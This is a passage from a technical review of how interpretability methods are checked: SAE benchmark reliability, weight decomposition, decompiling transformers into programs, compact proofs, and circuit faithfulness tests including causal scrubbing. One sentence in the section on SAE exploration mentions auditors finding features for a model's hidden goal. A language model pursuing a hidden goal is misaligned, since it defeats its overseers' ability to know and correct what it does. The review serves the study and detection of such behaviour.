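The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts perpendicular to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The encoder is also free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the random directions have essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent might be useful with a weaker match. Their tighter limit of 0.95 is more persuasive, because a latent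 that starts perpendicular to a feature can then reach a similarity of at most about 0.31. Under that limit, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

The results show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has learned feature directions. They don't show that the fully trained SAEs learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not SAEs in general. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines on each score.

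### Auditing SAEBench

Many of these indirect scores come from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of these tests, checking how much their scores vary between repeat evaluations, whether they improve as an SAE trains, and whether they track recovery of known features.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with the bias and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms recognition of that class more than recognition of other classes.

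To check the scores against ground truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and created artificial versions of three kinds of test. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and MCC (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). The last column shows how far apart two single evaluations on a Gemma SAE must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Smallest reliable difference |
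|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.039 |
| Interpretability | Not testable | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | Not testable | 0.004 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well and gave low scores to features outside the set the SAEs could be expected to learn. The correlation in the table is for single features; for concepts that combined several features, it was 0.48–0.55. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test could no longer separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

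A more basic problem with SCR is that it can rank a perfect SAE below trained ones. Chanin built an SAE containing 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations, and SCR with 10 latents removed ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP at the same setting had essentially no correlation with MCC (−0.03). With 500 latents removed, TPP had a correlation of 0.60 with MCC but −0.49 with firing F1. On Gemma, both SCR and TPP fell during training with 500 latents removed, and SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at the usual setting of 10. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

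Interpretability and editing scores require real language, so Chanin could not test them against known features. Low noise doesn't replace that test, because a score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

The thresholds in the table also don't account for randomness in training. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the editing score of a fully trained SAE had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across three seeds, more than ten times the smallest reliable difference for repeat evaluations of one SAE. Their 0.03 gap in sparse probing is slightly below Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for single evaluations.

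Small design changes are especially hard to judge. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the designs: four measures of reconstruction, one of causal editing, and two versions of a larger probing test with 113 datasets. On several of the other 27, the best design was different for each seed. A researcher who trained each design only once could easily have reported an improvement that was due to chance.

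### Random networks and repeat runs

Another way to test a score is to remove the learning from the language model instead of from the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores. In a control that gave each token a new random encoding every time it appeared, interpretability dropped to about chance.

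The SAEs may still have been right about the random networks. Text already contains sparse, meaningful patterns, such as particular words, and a random network can pass them on. An SAE latent for a word may therefore correctly identify something in the activations, but this doesn't show that training produced it.

Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, latents in later layers still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

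Researchers can also test whether a retrained SAE finds the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. It counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder both matched it to the same reference latent, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the shared proportion rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens.

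Two SAEs can agree without having recovered the true features, since both can make the same mistake, such as absorbing "golden retriever" in the same way. The runs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would otherwise be very unlikely. Agreement between fully independent runs could be lower.

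Disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds is not always serious. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents lay mostly in subspaces that did recur, so the SAEs may have represented the same information with different sets of directions. This would be a problem for anyone treating each latent as a real unit of the network, but less so for anyone who only needs the information.

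### What SAEs can do without the true dictionary

SAEs can find learned information even when their dictionaries are incomplete. Shi and colleagues review tests by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on records of chess games, where the state of the board provides part of the ground truth. The best SAEs scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board from latents that identified its properties precisely. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised transformer scored 0.01, so the best SAEs were not only describing the input. Supervised classifiers scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of what the network represented.

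In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Makelov and colleagues tried to control how GPT-2 performs indirect object identification by editing a few latents. Fully trained SAEs did much better than SAEs with frozen random decoders. This test is more demanding than general editing scores because the edits must reproduce the effect of a specific change to the prompt. The result shows that the trained SAEs' latents are useful for control, but it doesn't show that they are GPT-2's own features.

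SAEs can also make circuits smaller. Shi and colleagues report that about 100 latents explained most of a small Pythia model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. However, the SAE circuits also included the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct, and removing it severely disrupted the model.

Simpler methods are usually better for detecting a concept that someone can already name and label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with ordinary classifiers when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and when test data differed from the training data. It reports that logistic regression did better on average in all four situations, although SAEs did better on some individual datasets.

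SAEs are most useful for exploration, when nobody knows which concepts to label. An SAE can suggest a concept that an analyst had not considered, as when Anthropic's auditors found features for a hidden goal. The analyst can then test the suggestion with an intervention or a labelled dataset, so it doesn't matter much if the rest of the dictionary is wrong. It is much harder to show with an SAE that a model lacks some feature, because the SAE may have missed it.

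### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of a network in its weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that it is natural to look for mechanisms in the weights if training writes them there. The method splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. The aim is for each component to be simple and for any one input to need as few components as possible.

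For example, a small network can store the three features in two dimensions with the matrix W, whose columns are w₁, w₂ and w₃, and read them back by computing ReLU(WᵀWx). If only the first feature is present, only the first column matters. A natural decomposition therefore has three components, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition and tested it on three networks: one of this kind, one that computes more functions than it has neurons, and one that spreads its representations across layers. The method recovered the expected components in all three, with a small error. The ground truth is partly a judgement, since the paper describes the single-column matrices as reasonable candidates for the true mechanisms. That judgement is easy to defend for a network this simple but would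 be much harder for a language model.

Later versions made the method more practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) learned to predict how important each component is for a given input and tested the predictions with random ablations. Its predecessor had estimated importance from gradients and kept a fixed number of components. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looked only for the mechanisms behind chosen inputs. In a toy network with 100 mechanisms, one for each input feature, it targeted three features and recovered exactly the three corresponding mechanisms. This is a good test of selectivity because an extra component would have counted as an error. The targeted run needed about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

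*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a 67-million-parameter language model. Its version searches for the most damaging ablations instead of choosing them at random. Removing a component that is unnecessary for an input should be harmless, whichever other unnecessary components are also removed. This condition makes the method less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow pieces. When the team varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. With two activation-based methods, the number in use grew with dictionary size.

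A stable count is encouraging, but the model's true structure is unknown, so the count can't be checked against it. The decomposition also fell short of its own standard, because after 320 steps of searching, Bushnaq and colleagues could still find combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal drastically changed the model's output. Shi and colleagues identify another gap in the toy tests. Weight decomposition is meant partly to separate a network's real connections from accidental ones caused by overlapping features, but no one has yet tested this on a network whose accidental connections are known.

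## Checking a recovered algorithm

Proposing an algorithm for a network means claiming more than proposing a circuit does, because an algorithm predicts intermediate values as well as outputs. It should also hold for untested inputs, including longer ones. A validator can therefore test more, but the most common test, agreement with the network's outputs, covers few of these extra claims.

### Turning a transformer into a program

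Huang and colleagues decompile transformers trained in the ordinary way, translating their weights into a program in a variant of RASP. The translation begins with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. Attention heads become select and aggregate operations, and MLPs become elementwise operations. A project operation then turns each variable into scores for the possible outputs.

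The program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network, so it grows quickly. In the four-layer letter-counting network, which has four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The four heads in the last layer can each compare any two of the 2,000 variables available after the third layer, which takes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, select operations. These make up nearly all of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

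The translation is exact only under an assumption about layer normalisation, which divides each activation by its own standard deviation. This scaling varies with the input, and the method replaces it with a constant:

(x − x̄)γ / σ(x) + β becomes (x − x̄)γ′ + β

Here x̄ and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the activation's entries, γ and β are learned weights, and γ′ is the new constant. If a network relies on variation in σ(x), the replacement changes its outputs and the decompilation fails.

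The team next applies causal pruning, training a gate on each connection while penalising both the number of connections kept and any change in the output. A constant, trained to preserve the output, replaces whatever a closed gate removes. Finally, the team tries to replace the remaining operations with primitives from a small library, such as "read the previous position" or "copy each input to the matching output".

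### The program for the most frequent letter

The program recovered for the letter-counting networks has three lines, which compute each token's share, copy the letters' shares to their scores (ignoring special markers) and predict the letter with the highest score.

The network receives "aabbb" with a marker at each end, which makes seven tokens. At the final marker, line 1 gives 2/7 for a, 3/7 for b and 1/7 for each marker. The primitive in line 2 multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000, giving scores of about 2,857 and 4,286, and line 3 predicts "b". Because the multiplier is so large, the program puts almost all its probability on one answer even when the network does not.

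Huang and colleagues would not count that difference as an error, because their 90% threshold applies to match accuracy. This is the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts towards the task. The final programs for the one-layer and four-layer letter-counting networks scored 99% and 100%.

### Which networks decompile

The team trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and measured match accuracy on inputs of up to 150. They expected short programs only from networks that generalise to longer inputs, since earlier work had linked this ability to the existence of a short RASP program. Their tasks included algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The table covers the network that generalised best on each task.

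| Tasks | Decompiled, among networks that generalised | Decompiled, among networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The pattern was less consistent when the team trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven were successfully decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two were successfully decompiled although none generalised.

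The recovery method returned the same program for all ten letter-counting networks, even though their pruned circuits took seven different forms. This is encouraging, but a method that favours short programs might return the same program even for networks that work differently.

### Is it the network's own program?

Match accuracy compares only outputs, so a high score is weak evidence that the network runs the recovered program. The network's mistakes are more informative than its correct answers, because a program that describes the network should make the same mistakes. The final program for the one-layer letter-counting network was right on essentially every test input but matched the network on only 99%, so it seems to give correct answers on the few inputs the network gets wrong.

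The translation from weights provides better evidence, but the method also fits some parts of the program to the network's outputs, including the constants that replace pruned connections, the scaling in layer normalisation and many of the MLP functions. This matters little for the letter program, which has no MLP and almost nothing left to fit, but more for the sorting program, which has a match accuracy of 90% and relies on an MLP function that no primitive could replace.

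Much of the interpretation also depends on human judgement. Primitives replaced only 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations in the published programs. For the rest, a person has to work out what a table of numbers or a set of sample inputs and outputs means. Replacing operations with primitives can also make a program less accurate. Average match accuracy stayed at 95%, but one program for the interleaved votes fell from 92% to 80%, well below the team's threshold.

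Interchange interventions on the program's variables, such as swapping the share of b between two strings, could provide independent evidence. For the letter program, an analyst could also check whether the attention head gives roughly equal weight to every position.

Unusual inputs would provide another test. One of the decompiled programs handles brackets nested up to four deep. It allows another opening bracket when

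opening brackets − closing brackets < 4 × start markers

Every normal input has one start marker, so the limit is four. If the network compares these quantities, adding a second start marker should raise the limit to eight. This change would have no obvious cause in a network that tracked depth another way, so observing it would be strong evidence for the program. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network was never trained on inputs with two start markers.

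### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on networks that do not generalise to the networks themselves, which probably use complicated heuristics. But the test itself partly explains the result. If a network is always right on inputs of up to 50 tokens and always wrong on longer ones, a correct program would match it on only about a third of inputs between 1 and 150 tokens long, even if the network's method for short inputs were simple.

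The team checked this with six networks that were almost perfect at training lengths but did badly on long inputs. When it required a match only at training lengths, three could be decompiled, so their original failure to decompile did not show that they lacked a simple procedure for the inputs they could handle. The other three still could not be decompiled, which makes the team's explanation more plausible for them.

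The five formal-language networks that generalised but did not decompile are harder to explain. All five failed when the method made layer normalisation linear. For one of the languages, theory suggests that no program of the expected kind exists, so failure is the right result. But another is the language of brackets nested up to three deep. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, and a short program for depth three certainly exists, because changing the 4 in the rule above to a 3 produces one. Either this network solves the task differently or the method failed to find its program.

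When the team kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned, most of the networks that had failed still needed many of their connections. This suggests the assumption about normalisation was not the only obstacle. These networks could still be using a simple algorithm, spread over many redundant components.

A trial on networks with known programs would help separate these explanations. It would show how often the method misses a program that is there, and how often it returns a different program that gives the same outputs. Sun and Toneva's networks would suit this trial well because they use six algorithms for one task. Any of the six would score well on match accuracy for every network, but comparing the result with the known algorithm would show whether the method had found the right one. InterpBench's networks would be less useful because they lack layer normalisation, the step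 at which most failed decompilations broke down.

### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

The dispute over networks that combine permutations shows how hard it can be to tell which algorithm even a tiny network has learned. The network receives two permutations of five items and must output the permutation that results from applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses this setup, training on a random 40% of the pairs and testing on the other 8,640, so a network can do well on the test only by learning the rule.

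*A Toy Model of Universality* proposes a matrix algorithm that scores each candidate answer by multiplying the product of the two matrices by the candidate's inverse and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. With ordinary 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace is the number of items that the product and the candidate put in the same place. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. The network studied in most detail mainly used 4 × 4 matrices, for which each trace is lower by one.

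The evidence looked strong. Traces of the two kinds of matrix that this network used explained 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. Removing the hidden activity that encoded the product of the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss (the error that training minimises) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.8 or so that random guessing would give.

Stander and colleagues proposed that the network instead uses classes of permutations, such as all those that move the item in place 5 to place 1. The number of these classes that the product and a candidate share is also the number of items they put in the same place. This means both accounts predict the same pattern of output scores, so the correlation with traces could not show which was correct.

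The accounts differ on what happens inside the network. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on one permutation to a number that depends on the other. It outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Stander and colleagues give an example of a neuron that tests whether the item in place 5 ends up in place 1. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. Suppose the permutation applied first moves the item to place j, and the other permutation moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The neuron computes

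value of place k − value of place j

This is zero exactly when k and j are equal, which is when the item reaches place 1. If k is 2 and j is 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the neuron's activity counts against every answer that puts the item in place 1. If k is 4 and j is 2, the result is −4, so the neuron outputs 0, and a partner neuron with the signs reversed detects the mismatch instead.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Removing the neurons that did not follow any class left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, because the neurons in each pair then swapped roles. Using the absolute value as the activation function cut the average loss to less than a millionth of its original value. The account explains this improvement, since every neuron can then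 detect both kinds of mismatch. The team also searched the weights for the matrices and found only the simplest kind, a single number for whether a permutation is odd or even.

### How the neurons work together

Wu and colleagues showed that the interventions were weaker evidence than they seemed by repeating them on a network for which the class account could not be correct. The results pointed in the same direction. A failed prediction about an intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation, but a successful one may also fit other explanations.

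They also found that each earlier account described individual neurons correctly but was incomplete. The matrix account did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. The class account did not specify which values the neurons assign to places or how the neurons combine to select one answer.

In the circuits that Wu and colleagues found, groups of neurons share the same values. The smallest circuit has 25 neurons, one for each combination of a starting place and a final place. Using the values from the example above, it effectively gives each candidate answer a penalty:

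penalty = Σ max(0, value of place needed − value of place reached)

The sum covers the five items. "Place reached" is where the first permutation moves an item, and "place needed" is where the item would have to be for the other permutation to take it where the candidate puts it. For the right answer, the two places match for every item, so the penalty is 0. For a wrong answer, some differences are not zero, and at least one must be positive because the places reached and the places needed are the same five values, which makes the differences add up to zero. For example, if a wrong answer requires two items to exchange places 2 and 3, their differences are 2 and −2 and the penalty is 2, which is the smallest penalty a wrong answer can have.

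This explains why the values need to be shared. If every neuron had its own values, a wrong answer could have only negative differences, and would then tie with the right one. This also shows how the earlier accounts fit together. The five values come from projecting five evenly spaced vectors onto a line, and the 4 × 4 matrices permute these vectors. Each value is also constant across a class of permutations.

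The new account also explained a result it was not designed to explain. *A Toy Model of Universality* had found that networks learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another, which was puzzling because the two seemed equally complex. According to Wu and colleagues, the common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare kind at least 100. In a network with 128 hidden neurons, the rare kind would leave little room for anything else.

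### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues then compared the explanations using compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program based on each explanation computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the model's weights. This minimum should be close to the true accuracy and require little computation.

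At the extremes are two trivial proofs: running the network on every input, which gives its exact accuracy but takes a great deal of compute, and stating that accuracy is at least 0%, which is always true and takes no compute. The program must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong, so an analyst cannot get a good score just by asserting that the network works.

For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps:

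1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score.
3. Use the weights to calculate how much the real network could differ from the idealised one.
4. Count the inputs for which this difference is too small to change the answer.

In the circuit above, the margin is 2 for every pair of permutations, so calculating it once covers all 14,400 pairs. Suppose the real network could differ from the circuit by at most 1.5 on 90% of pairs and by as much as 2.5 on the rest. The proof then guarantees only 90% accuracy, even if the network is right every time.

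Across 100 networks, the proofs based on shared values took an average of 0.75 seconds, against 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but about half the networks had a guarantee near 100% and most of the others had one of 0%. Many of the failures occurred because the neurons did not share the same values or because some combinations of places were missing. Among the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

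The class account could still be true despite its guarantee of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when they translated it into a proof. In a fairer comparison, supporters of each explanation would write their own proof. But the shared-values account's high guarantees are strong evidence for it in the networks where it succeeds, because they depend on the actual weights being close to the idealised ones. That evidence settles the dispute for about half the networks. The others also have neurons that fit both earlier descriptions, but nobody has shown how those neurons combine to produce the answer.

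### Why compact proofs are hard to scale

Gross and colleagues developed the method on transformers that have one attention head and output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is 1 smaller. For the input 20, 20, 20, 21, the head therefore gives 21 about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of its attention.

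There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. One proof reduces the work by separating the network into its main paths and considering only sequences with at most three different numbers. Another uses the full explanation. The table gives averages for 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
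| Separate the main paths | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof is the most impressive because it takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Using the full explanation cuts the computation by another factor of 16, but the guarantee falls much further. Without one refinement in the calculation, that guarantee would have been only 34.9% for about the same computation. The score therefore depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof as well as on the quality of the explanation.

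Guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 unexplained parts of a network can each change the margin by 0.1 in either direction. If the changes are independent, they will typically add up to about 1, and a network with a margin of 2 will usually give the right answer. But a proof that can't rule out all 100 parts lowering the margin at once has to allow for a drop of 10, so it can't guarantee the right answer. In deeper networks, errors in one layer also affect the next. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and identify them as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

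Later work has mostly examined how compact proofs relate to other tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that they can evaluate a causal explanation whatever method produced it, and that they directly reward accuracy and simplicity. Compact proofs also require a precise definition of success, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but much harder for most of what a language model does.

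## Checking a circuit by behaviour when the true one is unknown

Faithfulness is one of three standard criteria for checking a circuit when the true circuit is unknown. Wang, Variengien and colleagues formulated the criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to test the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit they had traced by hand in GPT-2.

Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name and pass this information on, and then heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, and backup name movers, which take over if the main ones fail. The team left the MLP layers intact, so its tests apply only to the attention heads.

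### Faithfulness

Wang and colleagues measured performance as F, the average gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. If M is the full model and C is the circuit, faithfulness requires

|F(M) − F(C)|

to be small. To calculate F(C), the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect for itself. F was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

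The 87% depends heavily on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies of this kind and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. When they retested the IOI circuit with different procedures, its scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, while ablating at every position in the sentence lowered it. They consider ablating edges at specific positions the closest match to the original hypothesis. But this gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

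Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so faithfulness is 100% even though the circuit is wrong by 1 on each sentence. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and that the errors varied widely.

A score also applies only to sentences like those tested. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching (EAP) to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with filler text scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences. All these scores are low,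 so they show poor circuits as well as poor generalisation.

### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still omit components that the network uses. Suppose two separate groups of heads, C₁ and C₂, can each find the right name and produce a gap of 3 on their own. A circuit containing only C₁ is perfectly faithful but describes half the mechanism. GPT-2 has redundancy like this. When Wang and colleagues removed its three main name movers, the gap fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

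Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to remain similar when the same components are missing from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be C₁. The circuit then has nothing left and its gap is 0, while the model still has C₂ and a gap of 3. The difference of 3 exposes the omission.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team could not test them all. It tried random subsets, whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and a greedy search that chose heads one at a time to maximise the difference. The first two methods produced only small differences, but the greedy search produced one of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test. The team could not say why, because the subsets mixed heads with different roles.

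Completeness is still useful for comparing circuits. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers differed from the model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit, so faithfulness alone would favour the simpler one. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete than the published one, though the greedy search found similarly large faults in both.

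Minimality tests whether a circuit contains anything unnecessary. For each component v, the analyst looks for a subset K such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Removing K first matters because of redundancy. If a circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one head from C₁ may change nothing, but removing it after C₂ has gone could reduce the gap from 3 to 0.

Every component of the IOI circuit changed the gap by at least 1% of its original value, or about 0.04. This threshold is low, especially since the team could choose a different K for each component. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six circuits from earlier research and found that removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

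### Causal scrubbing

These criteria test which components matter, but a circuit could pass all three even if the analyst has misdescribed what each component does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the description too by making every replacement that should be harmless if the description is right.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the proposed explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results. Component C and the third number don't matter. The test might start with the input (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "true", and proceed as follows:

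1. D should hold "true", so choose another input for which this is the case, such as (1, 9, 2).
2. On that input, A should hold "false" and B should hold "true". For A, choose any input whose first number is 3 or less, such as (2, 7, 8). For B, choose any input whose second number is above 3, such as (0, 5, 1).
3. Compute A using the 2 from its chosen input, but take the other two numbers from a random input. Compute B in the same way, keeping only the 5.
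4. Compute C from a random input.
5. Combine these values in D and check whether the network still answers "true".

If A does in fact depend on the third number, step 3 will sometimes change A's value, and the network will perform worse over many trials. Causal scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same under many replacements at once and gives one score for the whole explanation, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests whether the output changes as an algorithm predicts. A score of 100% means the network performs as well as it did originally, and 0% means it does no better than when its answers are compared with shuffled labels.

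Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The explanation named three important heads and described in detail how they worked. Performance was 88% when the test included the details for two of the heads, 84% with the details for the third, and 72% with the details for all three. The first two scores are 12 and 16 points below 100%, and the last is 28 points below, which is the sum of the two. This would make sense if the two descriptions contained separate errors.

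The method also helped improve an explanation of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A". The usual explanation preserved only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. Revising it so that the model could match three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with other changes, raised this to 86%.

More specific explanations allow more replacements, so they tend to score lower. An explanation in which every detail of every input matters allows no replacements and scores 100%. Scores are therefore most useful for comparing equally specific explanations.

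Causal scrubbing can also miss errors. If two features always occur together in the data, it can't show which one a component represents. If an explanation leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, scrubbing them can improve performance and so hide other omissions. The number of paths to test can grow exponentially with depth, which makes the full procedure impractical for many larger models.

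In a later comment, one of the method's authors regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the scores, and suggested also judging an explanation by its usefulness, such as whether it helps people construct inputs that make the network fail. Wang and colleagues had already tried this with the IOI circuit. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

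### When agreement means very little

Agreement on sampled inputs is weak evidence if the output hardly varies. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* discusses an extreme example, a puzzle the trading firm published in early 2025. Solvers received all the weights of a hand-built network that outputs 0 for almost every input, and had to work out what it did.

The network computes an MD5 hash, a 128-bit fingerprint of the input text, and outputs 1 only if the hash matches a stored one. A random input has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of matching, so the explanation "it always outputs 0" would pass any realistic number of random tests. A million tests without an exception would justify 95% confidence that the explanation fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million. That conclusion would be correct, but it would reveal nothing about the computation in the network's 2,721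 linear layers (*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, 2026).

A circuit test would have the same problem. If every component were resampled from random inputs, the network would still output 0, so even an empty circuit would appear to reproduce its behaviour. Anyone reporting answer agreement should therefore check how well an empty circuit scores and include enough inputs that produce different answers.

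The student whose solution Jane Street describes made progress by looking just before the final comparison. For each of the hash's 16 bytes, the last two layers compute

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where v is the computed byte and x is the stored one. This equals 1 if v = x and 0 for any other whole number. The final layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if every byte matches. The computed bytes vary with the input, unlike the final output. When the student compared them with several common hash functions, only MD5 matched. A match across all 128 bits is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so a few tests at this layer are worth more than millions at the output.

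Even "it computes MD5" is only partly correct. The student found that the network has an unintended bug: it computes the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* checked its account on five short phrases, including the solution, "bitter lesson". All five outputs were as expected, but none of the phrases was long enough to trigger the bug. Random long inputs would not have exposed the bug in the output either, because the network almost always outputs 0 for them, whether the hash is right or wrong.

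### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, assuming that the one with the better score is the better circuit. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2026 by comparing circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from containing more of the network.

They gave each circuit two scores. The first was faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, measured with KL divergence:

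faithfulness = −average KL(full network's output ‖ circuit's output)

A faithfulness score of 0 is perfect, and lower scores are worse. The second measure, answer agreement, was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full network, even when that answer was wrong. The team always measured it with resampling, using three different replacement prompts for each test prompt. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with lower answer agreement has higher faithfulness.

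The tests covered ten networks from InterpBench, the collection with known circuits, and four tasks in pretrained language models. The four tasks were IOI, completing a range of years with a later year (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring) and predicting the letters of acronyms. For Greater-Than, the second score was the share of answers that were valid later years.

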